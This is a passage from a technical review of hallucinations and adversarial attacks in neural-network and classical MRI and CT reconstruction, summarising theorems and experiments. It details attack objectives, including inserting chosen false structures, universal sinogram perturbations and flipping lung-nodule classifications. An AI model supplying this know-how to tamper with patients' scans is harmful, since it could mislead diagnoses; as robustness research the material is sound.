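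Gottschling and colleagues tested this by adding two shapes, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse, to a brain image and training a network to recover the image from a fifth of k-space. The Mickey Mouse lay in the null space, while the thumb left a strong trace in the measurements. When they removed both shapes from the true image, the network's output still contained the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a CT version with 50 angles, a network trained on an image containing the word "SIAM" inserted the word into a scan without it. These details were artificial and chosen to be nearly invisible to the scanner, so the tests confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it affects real anatomy.

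Theorem 4.3 extends the argument to whole training sets. If a stable method has small errors on its training images, there are infinitely many larger collections of images, each containing the training set, on which it wrongly adds or subtracts a given nearly invisible detail almost every time. If training images make up at most 1% of the cases, the method makes this error in at least 99%. The theorem also holds if the test images are counted as part of the training set, so good test scores do not rule out this failure. But the larger collections are mathematical constructions, and the theorem does not show that brain scans form one of them.

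It also shows that, for each of these collections, an algorithm that uses information about the collection can compute networks that recover every image accurately, provided the network may depend on the measurements.

Classical methods can avoid these failures if true images have few non-zero values in some known representation and A maps different images of this kind to distinguishable measurements. Under these conditions, a method that searches for the sparsest fit to the data cannot transfer large details in this way. The conditions matter, because such methods were also vulnerable to worst-case noise in other experiments that Gottschling and colleagues review.

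### Feasible sets and the size of false details

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses the feasible set to determine how large a false detail can be. This set contains every realistic image that could have produced a given measurement with noise below some limit ε. The user has to choose which images count as realistic, for instance by taking a large collection of real scans.

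In the two-pixel example, suppose that every image with brightness between 0 and 10 is realistic and that there is no noise. A sum of 10 could come from any image on the line between (0, 10) and (10, 0), which are 14.1 apart. A sum of 2 could only come from images between (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are 2.8 apart. These distances are the diameters of the feasible sets, and the largest diameter for any measurement, here 14.1, is the worst-case kernel size. Noise enlarges the feasible sets. For example, with noise of up to 0.01, (5, 5) and (9, 1.01) can produce the same measurement, so both belong to its feasible set.

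Iagaru and colleagues define detail transfer by distance. When the true image is x, a method transfers a false detail d of size η if x + d is realistic and, for every noise value in some chosen set, the output lies within η of x + d but at least η from x. For at least one of those noise values, x + d must also be among the method's outputs.

The worst-case kernel size is an upper bound on the size of such details, provided that the method's output is always realistic and matches the measurements to within the noise limit. The output and the true image then belong to the same feasible set, so they cannot be further apart than its diameter. The proof allows any noise below ε, so the bound also holds against an attacker whose perturbation stays below ε.

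The error also has a lower limit, because if two images in a feasible set are a certain distance apart, no single output can be closer than half that distance to both. Theorem 3.6 of Iagaru and colleagues applies this to stable methods. Suppose a method returns only realistic images, and its outputs for all measurements within the noise limit stay within η of one image, where η is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. Then the method transfers a false detail of size η on at least one image in the feasible set. A deterministic method that always matches the measurements has the same problem, however unstable it is.

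These details, which Iagaru and colleagues call small, are small only relative to the feasible set. In the example with a sum of 10, η can be anything up to 7.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 10. The theorem also doesn't mean that every scan contains a false detail, because the method may happen to return the true image.

A stable reconstruction can therefore still be wrong, because stability only prevents a small perturbation from changing the picture much. Iagaru and colleagues point out that, for this reason, jittering (adding random noise to the inputs during training) does not protect against false details.

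The theorem does not apply to a method that violates one of its conditions. For example, if only (5, 5) and (9, 1) are realistic, a method that returns their average, (7, 3), is exempt because its output is not a realistic image. A stochastic method could return (5, 5) on some runs and (9, 1) on others, so anyone who ran it several times would see the ambiguity. Removing the ambiguity takes more informative measurements, less noise or better knowledge of which images are possible.

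### Tests on digits and brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues first tested these ideas on handwritten digits, which they shrank from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels and restored with a neural network. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had the same small version, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. The network restored the first 100 test digits without producing a false one, although it had not been trained on any 1s, 3s or 4s. But the closest small versions were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. When the researchers trained and tested networks with noise of size 0.3, false digits appeared, and at 0.6 they were more common and worse. One 4 came out as a 9. The restored digits still matched their noisy inputs, so a data consistency check would not have caught the errors.

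The MRI experiments used fastMRI brain scans at eightfold acceleration, with a simulated single receiver coil and a standard U-Net. Changes to the scans included adding and removing blood vessels, replacing the central ventricle and adding a pineal cyst. Only the part of each change that lay in the null space was kept, apart from some blending at the edges. Each altered scan looked realistic, yet the U-Net returned nearly the same picture as for the original. If the patient really had that cyst, the U-Net would have missed it even without an attack.

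Much of a brain mass, by contrast, showed up in the measurements, and the part left in the null space no longer looked like the original mass. The U-Net therefore could not have added the original mass to the image and still matched the data. So the risk depends on the particular detail as well as on the amount of missing data. The danger is probably lower for hospital scanners than in this test, because most of them use several coils. Another limitation is that the researchers judged by eye whether an altered scan was realistic.

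### Limits on finding a better network

Longer training does not necessarily help. Gottschling and colleagues call a method optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error over the images of interest. If (5, 5) and (9, 1) are the only possible images, the optimal answer to a sum of 10 is (7, 3), with an error of 2.83 either way. A network trained on (9, 1) until its training error is zero will return (9, 1) for that sum, so its error on (5, 5) is 5.66. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many collections of images, a stable method with very small training error cannot be optimal or even close to it. For some collections, no stable method can achieve a small error.

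Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, proved that for some problems, stable and accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can compute them to the desired accuracy. Their result applies only to particular families of problems, so it does not rule out useful networks for MRI or CT.

Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022) prove a more favourable result in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*. They assume that different images always produce different data, and that the device takes enough measurements for the exact inverse to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Under these assumptions, they prove that some network approximates the inverse and dampens small Gaussian noise. The average squared change in the network's output is at most about d/D times the average squared size of the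 noise, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary from image to image and D is the number of measurements. With d = 10 and D = 1,000, d/D is 1/100. They also prove that training on randomly perturbed data can find such a network.

This is compatible with the other theorems because the assumptions remove the ambiguity. The damping also depends on the noise being random. Most of that noise points in directions in which real data never vary, so the network can ignore it. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that looks like a real difference between two images.

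### False details in clinical scans

Hospitals already use commercial software of this kind. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, say the benefits of faster scans include greater patient comfort, shorter waiting lists and fewer movement artefacts. They also discuss hallucinations as a possible artefact.

One such product is Deep Resolve Boost, which reconstructs images from accelerated MRI scans. Hakim and colleagues compared it with standard scanning in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their results. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it matched or exceeded that of standard scanning in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination). Yet even with no attacker involved, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, commonly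 in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

The 84.8% is the share of sequences with new artefacts, not the share with wrong diagnoses, but some of the artefacts could mislead. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes resembled signs of disease, although the images looked slightly better overall and had less noise. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. Radiologists could catch these errors because they had independent measurements of the same tissue. The comparison does not show whether the missing measurements caused the artefacts, since noise or the network's training could also have contributed.

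*Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI* describes misleading artefacts in a hip scan. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The accelerated scan took a minute less and was reconstructed with the Deep Resolve Boost network. Its image showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse defect on the head of the femur. The radiologists used the conventional image as the reference and judged both findings false. This is a single case, and the accelerated scan also used less averaging and a higher resolution, so the network may not be the only cause.

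## Attacks on MRI reconstruction

Someone who can change k-space data before the reconstruction software runs can alter the image a radiologist sees. Most published experiments use untargeted attacks, which search for the small change in k-space that alters the image most. Influential tests in 2019 suggested that neural networks were vulnerable to such attacks but classical methods were not. Later tests showed that classical methods also fail when the attacker computes a perturbation specifically for them, and researchers have not settled which kind of method is less stable. More recent attacks concentrate on an important part of the image, such as an injured ligament, or try to insert a chosen detail.

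### The first tests of neural networks

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six published networks, four of them for MRI. AUTOMAP, the direct network described earlier, reconstructed small brain images from 60% of k-space. Deep MRI (also called DeepMRI-net), an iterative network trained on heart scans, used 33%, and DAGAN, a GAN for brain scans, used 20%. MRI-VN, an unrolled network for knee scans, used only 15% but had data from 15 receiver coils.

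To attack a network f, they looked for a change r to the true image x that makes

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards movement in the output, and the second penalises the size of r, with λ setting the balance. There is no fixed limit on r, so its size depends on λ and on how long the search runs. Searching for a change to the image, whose effect on k-space is Ar, lets a person look at x + r and check that it still looks like x.

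For Deep MRI, the researchers stopped the search at three points to get perturbations of increasing size, all almost invisible. The largest distorted the reconstruction so badly that a clinician would reject it. The smallest was more dangerous because it produced artefacts that could pass for anatomy. With AUTOMAP, both the perturbations and the damage they caused resembled white noise. A small heart symbol that the researchers had added to the brain image faded as the perturbation grew and eventually disappeared. Noisy scans are common, so a radiologist would have little reason to suspect that this one had lost a detail. MRI-VN also produced misleading artefacts after a barely visible perturbation, despite using 15 coils.

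Antun and colleagues also tested the networks without an attack, by adding card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images and checking whether they survived reconstruction. DAGAN blurred them substantially and MRI-VN did so moderately, while Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images contained nothing similar. A network can therefore be very good at recovering small details and still be very unstable, as expected from the theorems on accuracy and stability. The researchers also gave the networks more of k-space than they had trained on. Deep MRI improved, MRI-VN stayed about the same, and DAGAN got worse, so changing a scanner setting could be enough to degrade DAGAN's images.

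Antun and colleagues also ran a classical method on the same perturbed data to test whether the imaging problem itself caused the errors. The perturbations hardly affected this method, which searches for an image that fits the measurements and has few non-zero values in a wavelet-like representation. But they never computed a perturbation specifically for the classical method, so the comparison showed only that data chosen to make a network fail need not make another method fail. They wrote that misleading artefacts "may or may not be rare events", and that finding out would take large statistical tests of each network with each sampling pattern.

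### Attacks on classical methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked total variation in the same way as the networks. This is difficult because total variation produces an image by searching for the minimum of a formula, and an attacker needs to know how that minimum moves when the data change. They wrote out the steps of the search as one long calculation and ran backpropagation through it. They fixed the size of each perturbation as a percentage of the size of the measurements, started the attack from several random points and kept the worst result. They trained and tested more than 25 networks, which took over two years of computing time on graphics processors.

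Their most realistic test used fastMRI knee scans, reconstructing images of 102,400 pixels from 17,178 spatial frequencies. The networks had smaller errors than total variation, with and without an attack. Total variation blurred fine details, an effect the researchers compared to an oil painting, and stronger perturbations made this worse, while the networks' images stayed sharp. Under the largest perturbations, small structures resembling blood vessels appeared in the fat near the edge of the networks' images, but the centre, which matters most for diagnosis, was largely unaffected.

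In another test, on simulated images made of ellipses, the strongest attacks caused an iterative network to add ellipses that were not in the true image. When Genzel and colleagues reconstructed the same perturbed data with total variation, the same ellipses appeared. The attack had in effect added the ellipses to the measurements, so any method that fits the measurements would tend to show them. Perturbations made for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

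This finding matters for judging any attack that produces a false detail. A method is unstable if it turns a tiny trace in the data into a large feature. If the perturbation already contains most of the feature, a good reconstruction will contain it too, and whoever had access to the data is at fault.

Genzel and colleagues suspected that some of the earlier instability came from training on noiseless data. They trained an iterative network to reconstruct handwritten digits twice, once with added noise and once without. The version trained without noise broke down when the adversarial perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. Noiseless training may explain some of the instability Antun and colleagues saw, but not all of it, because they describe AUTOMAP's training data as having added noise. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable.

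Both of their MRI tests simulated a single receiver coil. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) used real 15-coil data from ten fastMRI knee scans at fourfold acceleration. They compared a U-Net, VarNet, a classical wavelet-based method, and ConvDecoder, an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They computed a perturbation for each method and tested each one on all four methods.

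All four methods were vulnerable. The perturbation designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the wavelet method, and vice versa. This explains the 2019 result, in which the classical method looked stable because the perturbations had been designed for other methods.

ConvDecoder seemed slightly more stable than the others and VarNet slightly less, but Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods. An attack is a search for the worst perturbation and can stop before reaching it, so a method may look stable only because the search did badly. The comparison was even less certain because the wavelet method and ConvDecoder required a different search procedure from the two trained networks.

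### Conventional multi-coil reconstruction

Hospitals were combining data from several coils long before neural networks arrived. In *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) attacked two standard methods for doing this, neither of which learns from other patients' images. CG-SENSE finds the image whose predicted coil signals best match the recorded ones, and GRAPPA estimates each skipped k-space value from nearby recorded values.

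The test used 15-coil knee data at fourfold acceleration. The researchers computed a perturbation for CG-SENSE with a single gradient step. It changed each pixel of the zero-filled image (the inverse Fourier transform of the incomplete data) by at most 1/255 of the peak brightness, about one grey level in an ordinary photograph. CG-SENSE failed visibly, and so did GRAPPA when given a k-space version of the same perturbation. Multi-coil compressed sensing, which adds a preference for images with few non-zero wavelet values, also failed, although the perturbation was not made for it.

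The explanation is the same as in the two-pixel example. Some patterns in the image barely show up in the data, so a method that recovers them also greatly amplifies any perturbation with the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an unrolled network and tested its components separately. Passing the perturbation through one of the small neural networks changed little, but passing it through one data-consistency step, which pulls the image towards the recorded data, visibly degraded the result. This suggests that the attack mainly exploited the data-consistency part of the network, which is borrowed from classical methods. The evidence consists of individual example images, so it shows that such failures are possible but gives little indication of how severe they typically are.

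### Why the conclusions differed

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team attacked and how it set the size of the perturbation.

| Study | Methods attacked with a perturbation of their own | Size of perturbation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Neural networks | No fixed limit, but nearly invisible | Networks are typically unstable |
| Genzel and colleagues | Neural networks and total variation | Fixed percentage of the measurements | Networks are at least as stable |
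| Darestani and colleagues | Trained networks, ConvDecoder and a wavelet method | Fixed fraction of k-space | All are vulnerable |
| Zhang and colleagues | CG-SENSE and an unrolled network | 1/255 of peak brightness per pixel | Conventional methods fail too |

The ranking of reconstruction methods can change as perturbations grow, so the noise levels tested matter. Genzel and colleagues raised the noise until total variation no longer gave acceptable images. In that range, a network only has to degrade less than total variation to look good. The study also made choices that favoured total variation, such as tuning it separately to each noise level.

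The choice of error measure can also change the result. Genzel and colleagues measured the total error over the image, but a small anomaly that adds little to this total may mislead a doctor. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, therefore measured the largest error at any one pixel. They attacked total variation with a loss that counted only the pixels inside a disc of radius five pixels, tried 64 disc positions on each of 50 ellipse images, and kept the worst result.

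Total variation reconstruction produced isolated bright spikes. On average, the largest pixel error in the output was about 9.4, 6.0 or 3.1 times the largest pixel change in the input when the scanner recorded 11%, 17% or 32% of k-space. These factors are close to the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements because a single bright pixel spreads evenly over all spatial frequencies. If the scanner records 17% of them, the zero-filled image shows the pixel at 17% of its true brightness. A method that recovers isolated bright pixels exactly must therefore brighten it about sixfold. Compressed sensing is accurate for sparse images because it makes this correction, so an attacker only needs to add the recorded part of a spike for the method to reconstruct it at full brightness.

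The same attack had much less effect on two of Genzel's networks at noise levels above 1%. Those networks were trained on noisy data, which makes them more stable but also less able to recover unusual details. The spikes also do not resemble disease, and except at very low noise levels, a spike was already visible in the perturbed input. Still, the experiment shows that classical methods cannot simply be assumed to be the safe choice.

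By 2024, Heckel and colleagues had found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive than classical ones to worst-case perturbations. A 2025 clinical review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, advises similar caution when introducing accelerated scans with either learned or classical reconstruction. Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, still start from the premise that small perturbations can cause major distortions in learned reconstructions.

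### Attacks on diagnostically important regions

The finding that the centre of the knee stayed largely intact came from attacks on the whole image. Such attacks cause damage wherever it is easiest, which in a knee scan may be the surrounding fat. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) instead counted only the error inside boxes that mark injuries and other abnormalities in fastMRI+, a set of annotations for the fastMRI scans.

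They attacked a U-Net and a VarNet at fourfold and eightfold acceleration, limiting the perturbation in each coil to 2.5% of that coil's signal. At the same noise level, attacks aimed at the marked regions degraded those regions much more than attacks on the whole image did. VarNet always gave the better images, but its SSIM fell about as steeply as the U-Net's. The similar drop surprised the researchers, because VarNet repeatedly compares its image with the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues' attack on an unrolled network mainly exploited that comparison, which may explain the result.

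A senior radiologist helped to interpret individual images. In one knee, the complete scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. With a perturbation of 2% at eightfold acceleration, the U-Net's image showed a thickened, swollen ligament that a doctor could mistake for an acute injury. VarNet's image could lead to a diagnosis of an old tear. Adding the perturbation to the complete k-space data caused barely visible changes. In another knee, the ligament was torn, but the attack made it look more uniform, so a radiologist could miss the tear.

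These examples are closer to evidence of clinical harm than any score is, but they don't provide an error rate, because the radiologist assessed selected images and the study did not measure how often doctors would reach a different diagnosis. The researchers also had to shrink both networks to fit their computers. Their VarNet used 8 rounds instead of 12, and they expected, but had not shown, that the full-size networks would behave the same way.

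The perturbations were similar in size to the thermal noise already in the scans. Morshuis and colleagues took this as a sign that comparable noise could plausibly occur in practice. But size alone does not make noise harmful. Genzel and colleagues found that Gaussian noise did not impair their networks at levels where adversarial perturbations caused artefacts.

The second part of the study is better evidence about failures that could happen by accident. The researchers rotated each scan by up to 5° in either direction, reconstructed it and rotated the image back. A patient could easily lie at such an angle. The search also needed no gradients or network parameters, since trying every angle in steps of 0.1° takes only 101 reconstructions. Rotation did less damage than adversarial noise, but in one case a rotation of 4.9° made a ligament look fuzzy in the U-Net's image. A doctor might take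 this for a tear, but the patient had only a mild sprain. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the image from complete data. The SSIM for this scan fell substantially over a range of angles, so the failure did not depend on one exact angle.

The researchers simulated these rotations, but a real change of position would also alter how the coils receive the signal. *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) reports a similar weakness to tiny spatial changes in the input. Other researchers have searched for small added features that networks fail to reconstruct. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) covers training against such failures.

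### Inserting a chosen detail

None of these attacks lets the attacker decide what the false image will show. Buğday and colleagues attempted this in February 2026. They took the normal reconstruction f(y), drew a short white line at its centre to make a target picture t, and marked the line's position with a mask m, which is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

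‖m ⊙ (f(y + δ) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (f(y + δ) − f(y))‖² / |1 − m|

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, |m| is the number of pixels inside the mask, and |1 − m| is the number outside it. The first part is small when the line appears, and the second is small when everything else stays the same. Dividing by the number of pixels keeps the large background from dominating. If the mask covers 60 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320 × 320 image, an error on a masked pixel counts about 1,700 times as much as the same error elsewhere.

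The attacker does not need a complete scan of the patient, because both parts of the formula use the network's own output. Buğday and colleagues changed only the real part of each complex k-space value, by at most 0.000001 in the units of the data. They used pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI knee and brain scans. To measure how visible the perturbation was, they compared zero-filled images made from the original and perturbed data. They then compared the models' reconstructions from the same two sets of data.

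| Model and scans | PSNR of inputs (dB) | PSNR of outputs (dB) | SSIM of inputs | SSIM of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 | 34.24 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 | 28.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 | 26.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 | 31.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 | 41.72 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

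The inputs were almost identical, but the outputs clearly differed more. For multi-coil brain scans with the U-Net, the gap between 61.72 and 26.00 dB means that the squared error, relative to peak brightness, was typically about 3,700 times larger after reconstruction. This is strong evidence that the U-Net amplified the perturbation.

A low output PSNR is weaker evidence that the attacker controlled the result. A perfect insertion would change only the line and leave the PSNR fairly high. For example, a 60-pixel line that differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range would give a PSNR of about 38 dB in a 320 × 320 image. An output at 26 dB has about 17 times as much squared error, so most of the change must lie elsewhere. Buğday and colleagues also report that inserting the line often distorted the image far beyond the mask. VarNet's 41.72 dB for brains is consistent with a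 precise insertion, but also with an attack that mostly failed.

The researchers also treated the formula's very small final values, around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. That is hard to reconcile with the U-Net's brain images, whose average normalised error was 0.76. If the second part of the formula had been close to its minimum, the background would have barely changed. The scale of the data may explain the small values. In an image with brightness values around 0.0001, squared errors are around 10⁻⁸ whether the attack works or not. Counting the reconstructions that visibly contained the line would have been more informative.

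The results also varied a lot around these averages. For the U-Net's brain scans, the output PSNR had a standard deviation of 11.06 dB, and the normalised error had a standard deviation of 1.07, which was larger than its mean, so some scans must have changed drastically and others much less.

Buğday and colleagues inspected examples themselves and marked the areas that they believed to be false. In knees, the shape of the joint often changed, especially with multi-coil data. In brains, the distortions tended to look like extra sulci, the grooves on the brain's surface. They judged the brain images to be less severely affected than the knees, although the U-Net's PSNR and SSIM were worst for brains, so the scores did not track apparent severity. No radiologists took part in a reading study. Whether the images would mislead a specialist is therefore unknown, although the added folds and altered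 joints make it plausible. (Comparing image scores against a total variation reconstruction also failed to expose the attack.)

The researchers drew a white line in the scan, which does not represent a disease. They suggest, but did not test, copying a real abnormality, such as a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee), from one patient's scan into another's. This might be harder or easier than drawing a line, depending on how strongly the abnormality affects the recorded part of k-space. The attack also requires the network's parameters and access to the raw data. Darestani and colleagues note that an MRI scanner is a closed system with no obvious adversary inside, which is why they and many others use attacks mainly to study worst-case faults.

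Buğday and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that ordinary noise can easily cause false structures. They searched for harmful perturbations and did not report how often random ones of the same size had a similar effect.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models came into use for MRI after most of these tests. They are normally stochastic, so the theorem about deterministic restoration does not apply to them, but they can still be vulnerable to attack. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested one on brain scans from a large study of Alzheimer's disease, using 13,651 scans for training and 108 for testing.

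A direct attack on the diffusion model would have to backpropagate through the whole sampling process, which evaluated the network 2,000 times for each image. Han and colleagues avoided this by computing perturbations for two other networks, ResUNet++ (a relative of the U-Net) and the iterative network i-RIM, and using them against the diffusion model. This black-box attack requires no access to the diffusion model, but it assumes that perturbations carry over between methods.

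The diffusion model's SSIM fell sharply as the perturbations grew, as did the other networks'. In one example, a perturbation made for ResUNet++, 1% the size of the k-space signal, caused the diffusion model to produce false grey-matter structures. Stronger perturbations left a grainy pattern resembling Gaussian noise, which the researchers thought clinicians might find harder to recognise as a fault than the other networks' artefacts.

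Han and colleagues suspect that the altered k-space data misdirect the denoising steps. Their settings make this plausible, because after each step the method replaced the model's values on the recorded part of k-space with the measured ones. This put back into the image any of the perturbation that the model might have removed. A method that gave the measurements less weight would pass on less of the perturbation, but it would also make less use of accurate data.

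The ease of transfer seems to conflict with Darestani's results, in which perturbations mostly harmed the method they were made for. But the two teams tested different methods, and a U-Net and a wavelet method may have less in common than a U-Net and a diffusion model trained on the same brain scans. Alternatively, the perturbations may already have contained some of the false structure, like the ellipses in Genzel's test. Han and colleagues suggest that total variation might resist these attacks better, but did not include it in their comparison. Running it on the same perturbed data would have helped show whether the false grey matter came from the diffusion model or the data.

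## Attacks on CT reconstruction

An attacker who can alter a CT scanner's sinogram can ruin the whole image, reuse one perturbation on many patients, or change the look of a single lung nodule. Gandikota and colleagues tested all three attacks on simulated low-dose chest scans. Neural networks produced the best images from unaltered data but failed far worse than classical methods under whole-image attacks. Classical methods also failed when the attack targeted a single nodule.

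### Whole-image attacks

Gandikota and colleagues compared six methods on scans from LoDoPaB, the collection with 1,000 angles and few photons per reading. Filtered back projection and total variation are classical methods. FBP-Unet cleans up the output of filtered back projection with a U-Net, and iRadonMap learns the back projection itself. The other two are unrolled networks. Learned gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce its mismatch with the sinogram, and a small network shapes each adjustment. Learned primal-dual also keeps a working version of the sinogram, and updates it and the image in turn.

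The attacker knew every parameter of the method and could change each sinogram reading by up to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the range of readings. For the untargeted attack, the researchers ran a 20-step search from five random starting points and kept the worst result. They attacked total variation by backpropagating through all 500 steps of its reconstruction, so the perturbations were designed for that method, unlike those used on the classical method in the 2019 MRI tests.

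| Method | PSNR, normal data (dB) | PSNR, 1% attack (dB) | PSNR, 5% attack (dB) | Lower bound on Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 30.37 | 25.18 | 13.02 | 15 |
| Total variation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 12.99 | 17 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 8.64 | 30 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 6.24 | 44 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.47 | 18.39 | 7.38 | 47 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 0.36 | 143 |

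Learned primal-dual was the most accurate method on normal data and the least stable. Under the 1% attack it fell by 26 dB, a roughly 400-fold increase in squared error, compared with about fourfold for total variation and threefold for filtered back projection. The instability surprised the researchers because learned primal-dual refers back to the sinogram throughout its calculation. These networks were trained on data with simulated photon noise, so the cause cannot be noiseless training, which Genzel and colleagues suspected of causing some earlier failures.

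The 1% attack is also smaller than the noise in the scans. When a good reconstruction of normal data passes back through the forward model, the result matches the sinogram at about 36.5 dB, and most of the remaining mismatch is presumably noise. The normal and attacked sinograms match at about 40 dB, so the perturbation's mean squared size is less than half that of the noise. At 2.5% and 5%, the perturbation is larger than the noise, so those results are weaker evidence about attacks that could pass unnoticed.

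The Lipschitz bounds are the largest ratios found among 1,500 attacked examples per method. Sinogram readings and pixel values have different units, so a bound of 15 does not by itself mean that filtered back projection is unstable. The comparison between methods matters more, and the bound for learned primal-dual is more than nine times that of filtered back projection on the same data.

In a second test with 200 angles, iRadonMap had the highest bound (125), followed by learned primal-dual (108). The order among the networks therefore depends on the scan, although the classical methods again had the lowest bounds (30 and 34). The bound at least roughly doubled for every method except learned primal-dual, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to the harder reconstruction problem. Much of the increase may instead come from the smaller perturbation. With a fifth as many readings, changing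 each by 1% gives an overall perturbation about 2.2 (√5) times smaller, so the ratio of image change to perturbation roughly doubles even if the image changes by about the same amount. Filtered back projection had almost the same PSNR under the 1% attack in both tests.

These results favour classical methods over learned ones, though Buğday and colleagues still saw no consensus on the question in 2026.

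### Universal and transferable perturbations

The attacks above need a separate calculation for each patient. For a universal attack, Gandikota and colleagues computed one perturbation per reconstruction method from 100 scans and added it to 100 other scans. At the 1% limit, reconstruction quality on the unseen scans fell from 35.92 to 7.93 dB for learned primal-dual, from 31.87 to 23.27 dB for total variation, and from 30.53 to 23.27 dB for filtered back projection. The damage was nearly as great as on the scans used for the calculation, so an attacker could prepare the perturbation before the patient arrived.

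Filtered back projection is linear, so adding a given perturbation to the sinogram always adds the same pattern to the image, whoever the patient is. Because the networks are nonlinear, the experiment was needed to show that they share this weakness.

The universal perturbations also did more damage, on average, than the perturbations computed for individual scans. A thorough search on each scan would have done at least as much damage, because the universal perturbation is one of the options available to it. The 20-step searches must therefore have stopped well short of the worst case, so the earlier table understates the vulnerability of all six methods.

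Perturbations also transferred between methods. The next table gives the PSNR in decibels for four of the methods at the 2.5% limit.

| Perturbation made for | Filtered back projection | Total variation | FBP-Unet | Learned primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.37 | 31.62 | 35.47 | 35.73 |
| Filtered back projection | 18.68 | 18.32 | 16.19 | 16.19 |
| Total variation | 19.19 | 18.32 | 16.94 | 16.75 |
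| FBP-Unet | 22.03 | 21.38 | 12.19 | 14.10 |
| Learned primal-dual | 26.39 | 26.52 | 25.33 | 3.38 |

The perturbations made for classical methods transferred best. Filtered back projection has no trained parameters, so an attacker who knows the scan geometry can compute a perturbation for it and use that perturbation against a network whose parameters are secret. Under this perturbation, the networks even produced worse images than filtered back projection did. This is useful evidence that the networks are less stable, because it does not depend on how well the researchers searched for each network's weak points.

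Learned primal-dual was again the exception. The perturbation designed against it destroyed its images but did the least harm to the other methods, so its extreme sensitivity seems to come from something specific to that network.

Universal perturbations also transferred. At the 5% limit, the perturbation made for filtered back projection lowered the image quality of all four networks to between 7.7 and 10.6 dB on unseen scans. Images this poor are obviously bad, so an attacker could make a scanner useless or force repeat scans, with their extra radiation, but could not mislead a radiologist about a particular patient.

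### Changing a single nodule

The localised attack is closer to deception. Gandikota and colleagues used a neural network that classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant to steer the perturbation. If C is the classifier, c is its prediction for the nodule in the normal reconstruction, and "crop" cuts out the area around the nodule, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise E(C(crop(f(y + δ))), c), with no reading changed by more than ε

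E is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier becomes less confident in its original prediction. To protect the rest of the image, the researchers drew a blurred spot over the nodule, computed the spot's sinogram, and multiplied the perturbation by that sinogram at every step. This concentrates the changes on X-ray paths that pass through or near the nodule. The search ended when the prediction flipped or after 50 steps.

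The prediction flipped in all 100 scans for all six methods at all three limits. At the 1% limit, the average PSNR in decibels inside and outside the nodule area changed as follows.

| Method | Inside, normal | Inside, attacked | Outside, normal | Outside, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 31.45 | 22.29 | 30.86 | 30.83 |
| Total variation | 31.84 | 22.70 | 32.37 | 32.32 |
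| Learned gradient descent | 34.86 | 22.02 | 35.82 | 35.71 |
| iRadonMap | 34.07 | 18.85 | 35.27 | 35.12 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.67 | 19.43 | 36.95 | 36.61 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.97 | 18.34 | 37.23 | 35.08 |

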